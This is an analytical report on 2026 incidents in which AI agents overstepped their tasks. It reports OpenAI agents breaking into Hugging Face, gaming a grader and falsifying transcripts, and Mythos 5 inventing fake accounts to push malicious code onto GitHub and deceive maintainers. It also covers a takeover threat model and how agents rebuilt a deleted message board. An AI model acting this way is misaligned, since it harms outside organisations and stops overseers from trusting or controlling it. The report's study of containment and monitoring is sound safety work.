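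Language models did most of the classifying. Anthropic's staff designed the classifiers and read outputs the classifiers flagged, but could not check everything. The company has the most confidence in comparisons that use the same classifier under different conditions, such as the rise from 11% to 88%. The contrast between 1% and 79% is less reliable, because one figure comes from remarks the model volunteered and the other from answers to a direct question, but only a very large error could eliminate a gap of that size. Some of the smaller differences are hardly evidence. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers immediately after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions.

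The wording of a question also changed the answers, and a question can suggest an idea the model did not already have. When Opus 4.7 conceded that it had no authorisation, someone had just suggested to it that a real company's system might not be covered. Models often give way under that kind of pressure. The concession was correct, which makes it more informative, but it doesn't prove that the model knew this before it was asked.

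Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something and how much weight its explanations deserve. The company was also judging its own products. Its September finding was more damaging to it than the July one, which is some reason to take the September finding seriously. Outsiders have more reason to want an independent check on the company's reassuring conclusions, such as that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that current training methods can probably correct it. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record so that outsiders can analyse it, but in July it withheld the other records to protect the organisations affected.

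METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, but does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. The agreement, announced in September, ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to Anthropic's employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Two METR publications on Anthropic have appeared since then, but neither is the promised investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that assessment, saying it could help competitors. Even a thorough independent investigation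 of the incidents might therefore leave the public relying on METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

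## The Hugging Face attack: agents that recognised the limit and crossed it

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while calling them simulated. By contrast, many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 described it in their reasoning as an outside company that their task did not cover, and they joined the attack anyway.

The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outsiders found while working at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave.

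### A benchmark with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real security flaws. An agent receives a program and an input that triggers a known flaw, and has to develop this into an attack that retrieves hidden data, called a flag (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). The best model in the paper, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit.

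Some of the tasks are impossible, because a flaw that makes a program misbehave doesn't always give an attacker a way in. In one task, the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. The developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether anyone could exploit a given flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any of its models.

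On 7 July the company began launching tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. Each had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal service, and agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent asked for ideas about its impossible task. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

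On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

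### Why agents that had the answers kept going

At first the agents seemed to have wanted the solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats this early explanation. But most of the agents on the board already had a way to produce the answers, and Wijk and colleagues reconstructed a more roundabout motive:

1. Many agents had tasks that they could not solve as instructed. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.
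2. Within hours of the board's first message, agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target.
3. Some read the ExploitGym paper, in which a correct flag is not enough. Wang and colleagues also have an AI judge read the record of each attempt and reject it if the agent did not use the intended flaw.
4. The agents concluded that a calculated flag would fail. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they expected the judge to notice.
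5. They therefore looked for a way to make a cheat pass as a legitimate solution, and for this they wanted to know exactly how the grader worked.
6. Hugging Face hosts datasets and records of other agents' attempts at similar tasks. The agents hoped to find clues about the grader there, and broke in to look.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks. OpenAI writes that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

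The agents' mistake was reasonable, since the paper and their instructions both implied that something would check their method. It also took considerable skill to make. A weaker agent that never got online to read the paper might have submitted the flag and stopped.

If the agents had had better information about the grader, they probably would not have carried out the attack, but they would still have cheated, and sooner. Like the indifferent planner in the database example, they could predict what people wanted but gave it little weight.

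The agents were fairly well organised in pursuing the mistaken plan. One agent with a large budget took over the work of the board's founder and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents built shared tools, claimed jobs and vetoed one another's plans, though not always sensibly. One announced a high-stakes plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents also looked for ways to tamper with the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the grader they imagined, and falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

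### What the agents wrote about the limit

One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues found many remarks of this kind, and no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so the evidence shows that agents commonly knew the attack was out of scope, but not that all 700 attackers did. An agent that wrote that the attack was out of scope was overreaching even in METR's narrower sense, which requires the agent to know that it is.

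Recognising the limit rarely stopped an agent from joining the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Most of them did so soon after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Some may have taken part only briefly.

The 90% figure doesn't mean that nine out of ten OpenAI agents would attack a company. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents ever used the board, and most of those had gone there looking for a way to cheat. The 533 also didn't decide independently. Nearly all were copies of one model reading the same messages, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade many others.

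An AI system classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
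| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60% of these agents attacked mainly because of the grader, and about 30% mainly for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

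Only 21 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, but agents in general showed more concern for peers in the rest of their work. They usually shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, often after a recruiter had pressed them to. One agent that agreed had a very large budget left but believed it was poisoned. It reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so sacrifice was "rational".

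Agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

A few agents refused to join. One judged that another agent was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI quotes a second that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." These agents had the same training as the ones that joined and could read the same board, so neither the model nor the situation made joining inevitable.

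Other agents set odd limits. When one proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had found the exposed logins and developed the first successful attack on Hugging Face.

A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. An easy way to report problems might have helped some of them, but the agents that complained they had no way to report did not look for one.

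### How much the benchmark contributed

OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether ExploitGym itself had contributed, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that it had. Impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks concerned flaws in existing software, agents tried to download other versions of it, which led them to the shared software service and, through it, to the board. Many agents ran at once, and some had budgets that let them work for days, which made large joint projects possible.

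OpenAI's figures support this. The 198 tasks that no model had solved accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The other 700 accounted for 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This gap may be partly due to how long the agents worked, as well as to frustration. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board, and an agent with an unsolvable task has little reason to finish early. An unsolved task may also have been solvable.

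The benchmark explains why so many agents looked for another way to succeed, but an agent given an impossible task can also report that it is impossible. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and traced some of their habits to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which strengthened the behaviour. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

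### A failure of containment, of training or of the group

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and warns that many agent actions do not amount to "a rogue AI". The case for blaming containment is strong. OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a service that could reach the internet, and did not run its usual monitoring of their reasoning. It also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

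However, OpenAI's agents had to find and exploit previously unknown flaws to get out, unlike the Claude models in Anthropic's tests. Better isolation would have stopped the damage, but it would not have changed what the agents were willing to do once they found a way out.

OpenAI's technical report emphasises reward hacking more. It describes the attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This explanation fits the agents' preoccupation with the grader. It accounts less well for agents that gave up their own chances in order to help others, although those that thought they were poisoned believed they had little to lose.

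Calling the July attack an "outlier" also seems too reassuring. Its scale was new, but the habits behind it had appeared earlier. OpenAI's review found that agents had improvised ways to communicate during training, and that the more serious cases rose sharply over one training run. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

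Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, was most alarmed by how the agents behaved as a group. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, by a route that starts with agents taking over an AI company from within. She argued that another jump of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. She expected them to be able to do this within about six months. The hidden group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

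The board made the agents more dangerous than the same number working alone. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into an outside company. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, but on average only 1.2 agents get in. If the agents share what they find, a single success can let in hundreds. The group also weakened the agents' restraint, as the agent that waited for a "GO" shows.

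The later steps of Cotra's argument are much more speculative. "More than halfway" is a personal judgement, as there is no agreed scale for measuring this. The agents were trying to pass a test, got in one another's way and made little effort to deceive humans. The records contain no evidence that they sought lasting power. But the attack showed that a large group of agents can form without anyone planning it and do serious harm in pursuit of a trivial goal. This makes reward hacking a more serious problem than it seemed when it meant one agent editing its own tests.

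### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had earlier proposed that investigations of this kind should cover all three. The account of the models' training therefore relies solely on what OpenAI said.

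OpenAI also set the period covered, which excluded the agents' later break-in to its own research systems. It could redact anything not public and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

Critics argued online against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI controlled its terms and will decide whether to invite the same people back. The investigators acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

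In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the investigators back after they objected that their data was incomplete. An early set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set of about 1,300 covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. The published findings are also unflattering to the company. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote that week, but much weaker evidence of how likely this is to happen again.

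Three people had only six days, far too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

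They also could not question or rerun the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. They could read the agents' stated reasons but could not test whether those reasons influenced what the agents did. Anthropic had tested this in Mythos 5 and found that its stated reasons had little influence on its actions. So the agent that wrote "peers doing it" might have attacked Hugging Face even if it had been alone.

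## How the deployment setup changes what happens

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not test whether a clearer instruction or an easy way to give up would have stopped it. Anthropic was able to rerun the models from its own incidents and found that small changes to the setup sometimes changed their behaviour completely.

The deployment setup can change what an agent chooses to do and how much damage that choice does. Suppose an agent has to rebuild a test database. If it reads "leave the live database alone" and obeys, the instruction has changed its choice. If its login doesn't open the live database, the agent may try just as hard to get in, but it will fail. In the accounting formula, the instruction lowers p, the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, and the restricted login raises b, the share of attempts that the setup stops.

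| Part of the setup | Effect on what the agent chooses | Effect on what a choice can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Can make it stop or ask | None |
| Access rights | May make it stop, ask or look for another login | Limit which systems it can change |
| Isolation | May make it less careful, if it thinks nothing it does is real | Keeps damage inside the sandbox |
| Reversibility | Usually none | Lets people undo the damage |
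| Approval steps | A refusal tells it that it lacks permission | Stop the acts that the reviewer refuses |
| A way to quit | Gives it an alternative to overreach | None |

Monitoring mostly limits damage, by letting people or software stop an agent partway, though an agent that knows about it may also choose differently.

### Reminders, prohibitions and a way out

Anthropic replayed the record of Mythos 5's attack from points near its harmful actions, after inserting a reminder from the user that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope and that the model should not interact with any other system. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. That figure fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

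Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already read. The other two July incidents showed the same pattern. This is a problem for long tasks. Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so any rule in the opening instructions would soon have been far behind it. Nobody knows how weak such a rule would become, because the decline was already slowing by the third turn. The model was also well into its plan when the reminder arrived, and a rule read at the start might have kept it from adopting the plan. The surrounding software could repeat the limits just before risky steps, such as the first connection to an unfamiliar system.

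For Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in the belief that it had permission, Anthropic varied the evidence about the company and about the permission:

| What Anthropic added to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
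| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each kind. If that was the number, the notice reduced the more serious acts from ten to one. The operator's message was more forceful than the notice and also came from the person in charge, so the experiment can't show whether the force or the source made the difference. It does show that a single sentence about permission can affect a model's behaviour more than evidence that its target is real.

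The wording of a limit matters too. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions had wrongly told the models that they were offline. According to the company's August account, it therefore now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake.

The third experiment gave the unreleased research model a way to quit a task that had become impossible because the target had shut down. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that if a fault in the environment prevented the model from finishing, it could end the task with a particular command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model always quit within four turns in replays that started when it discovered that the target was gone. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started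 later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

The model therefore had no fixed determination to attack anyone, and the exit worked best before the model had put effort into another plan. An exit also has to function. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up, but a software fault kept it running. An agent might also use an exit to avoid a task that is difficult but possible, which is easier to catch if the agent has to give a reason. Other models may be less likely to use an exit, since OpenAI's agents rarely gave up even on impossible tasks.

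Each of these results comes from one run by one model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

### One test, seven models

Running different models in roughly the same setup shows how much of their behaviour the setup does not determine. AISI did this in July 2026 without intending to study overreach. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. Agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify what agents could do on the internet, as OpenAI (2026) noted in its account of the tests.

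AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed adding malicious code to the project, then invented several people to persuade the maintainers to accept the change. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had a second fake account back up the denial, after deciding to wait a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback" (diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

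A human maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. In the first, it used an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. In the second, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

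| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If all the models had been equally likely to overstep, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs would be about 1 in 3,000. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

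The clean record of the other five models is less informative than it looks because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that overstepped in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of a clean record over nine runs.

AISI named several contributing factors. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. No one had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders online. AISI said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that AISI's technical report also lists the disabled filters as a possible factor.

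Apart from the agents' persistence, these are all features of the test. They made the overreach possible and some of them probably encouraged it, but they don't fully explain it. In some runs, agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. All 122 runs had open internet access and no hacking filters, yet AISI found nothing unsanctioned in 112 of them. However, if Mythos 5 received more of the faulty prompts than the other models, the setup would explain part of its high rate.

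### Limiting what a mistake can cost

Some protections work whatever the agent decides. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its current task requires. Backups make damage reversible, and a confirmation step requires someone to approve an action before it happens.

To see how they differ, take the case from Anthropic's log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Suppose those branches hold $20,000 worth of colleagues' work that exists nowhere else, and that a nightly backup would save all but the last day's work, worth $1,000. Suppose also that the user refuses dangerous requests 13.6% of the time, like the paid testers in Anthropic's study.

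| Protection | Expected loss once the agent attempts the deletion |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| A confirmation prompt | 0.864 × $20,000 = $17,280 |
| A nightly backup | $1,000 |
| A prompt and a backup | 0.864 × $1,000 = $864 |
| A login that cannot delete branches on the server | $0 |

The agent makes the same bad choice in every row. The narrow login does best here, but it would also stop the agent from deleting the shared branches if the user wanted that. The user would then have to delete them personally or grant more access for that one task.

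Least privilege also fails if the agent can choose its own privileges, and a narrow login gives little protection if the agent can find a broader one. Anthropic reports that when someone there asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it. In another case from the company's incident log, an agent whose login failed began searching configuration files for other credentials.

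Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, or one mistaken command might delete both the work and the copy. Even then, they help only with some kinds of damage. Replit's rollback function recovered Jason Lemkin's deleted records, but no backup can make leaked medical records private again. A setup can therefore safely let an agent edit files in a project that keeps every earlier version, while restricting actions that send data elsewhere.

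### Why people approve almost everything

The confirmation prompt does badly in the table because people get used to approving. Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The company had reported 93% in an earlier post.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command. They also refused less often as a session went on, which security engineers call approval fatigue.

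Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Yet when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have had more reasons to dislike a plan than a command, but plans are also rarer and easier to understand. A prompt that reads "delete 60 branches, 22 of them created by other people" would probably get more attention than the raw command, especially if it were the only prompt that day.

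Automatic checks don't get tired, but they have other weaknesses. When Anthropic's check let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but misinterpreted something the user said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a dangerous action.

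Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

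A refusal can also change what an agent does next. Anthropic applied the check to the records of the July incidents and found that it would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a slightly different version of the same action, which the check refused again, so the check mainly limited the damage. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company after a refusal and went back to gathering information.

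The research model rarely tried again after a refusal, but the check would have refused only 7% of its actions. The rate may be this low because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the check's instructions permit.

### Whether these are ordinary security failures

Many security specialists attribute the summer's incidents more to weak controls than to the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the models pursued the goals they had been given, and that companies should focus on what agents can reach and are permitted to do. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the disabled filters.

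There is good evidence for this view. Proper isolation would have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's tests. In a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, someone had again left the internet connected by mistake, and the fictional target's name again matched a real website's. OpenAI's model broke into the real site. Fixing these faults is an obvious first step, since they led to incidents with models from two developers.

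Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, works in system safety, a tradition that she told MIT News began with American missile engineers in the 1950s. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she wrote, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). Accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact badly. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) therefore recommends shifting from making components more reliable to enforcing limits on how the whole system behaves.

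Her accident model, STAMP, treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, including managers and regulators as well as machines. Each controller acts on the level below and needs feedback about the results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that analysts look for places where a control action could be missing, wrong or late, then add controls or, preferably, redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise.

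Under this approach, Anthropic's July incidents had several causes. Staff at Anthropic believed the sandbox was sealed and had no check that would have shown otherwise. The model received the same false information in its instructions. Nothing stopped a run when an agent reached the internet, and no person was following the runs closely enough to intervene. Fixing the connection would remove one cause but would not provide the missing feedback.

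Leveson's account fits poorly with the view that the model was not at fault, though some take it to support that view. The model is part of the system, and the company that trains it partly controls its tendencies. Blaming only the open connection singles out one component, just as blaming only the model does. On this account, Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without alignment environments is as much a part of the accident as the network settings.

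It is still uncertain whether her methods work well for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to frontier AI and argues that safeguards can interact in ways that examining each one alone would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites evidence that STPA can find causes that less structured methods miss, but does not compare it with other structured methods. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems.

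One reason for doubt is that capable agents look for ways around the controls. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using as a message board, revoked their credentials and deleted the board, the agents recreated it by another method. Human workers also get around controls, unlike a faulty valve, and STPA was designed for systems that include people, so the difficulty is not entirely new. But thousands of agents can try far more workarounds in a night than human workers can.

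Anthropic replies to the containment view that no layer of protection is perfect, so Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". People who design a setup have to anticipate which actions will be dangerous, and a more capable agent can find some that they missed. Removing every dangerous possibility would also make the agent much less useful, since many jobs require the internet or a login to something valuable. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, points out that developers have enormous financial incentives to train this behaviour away and have not managed to, which he takes as a sign that the problem is stubborn.

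The differences between models in AISI's tests support this reply. Suppose a fault opens the internet to 1,000 runs at once. A model that oversteps as often as Mythos 5 did in those tests would take unsanctioned action in about 210 runs, while a model with a 1% rate would do so in about ten. Better character would therefore prevent most of the harm even with the connection open.

A model with good character still needs containment. Mythos 5 could obey a reminder and then, three turns later, act in most replays as if it had never read the reminder. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

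The usual argument for having both isolation and a well-behaved model is that two imperfect layers rarely fail together. If the isolation fails in one test out of 100, the model oversteps in one out of 100, and the failures are independent, both will happen in one test out of 10,000. In Anthropic's incidents the failures were not independent, because the false belief that the sandbox was sealed both left the connection unchecked and misled the models. If an error of this kind raises the model's chance of overstepping to one in five, both layers will fail in one test out of 500, 20 times as often as if the failures were independent.
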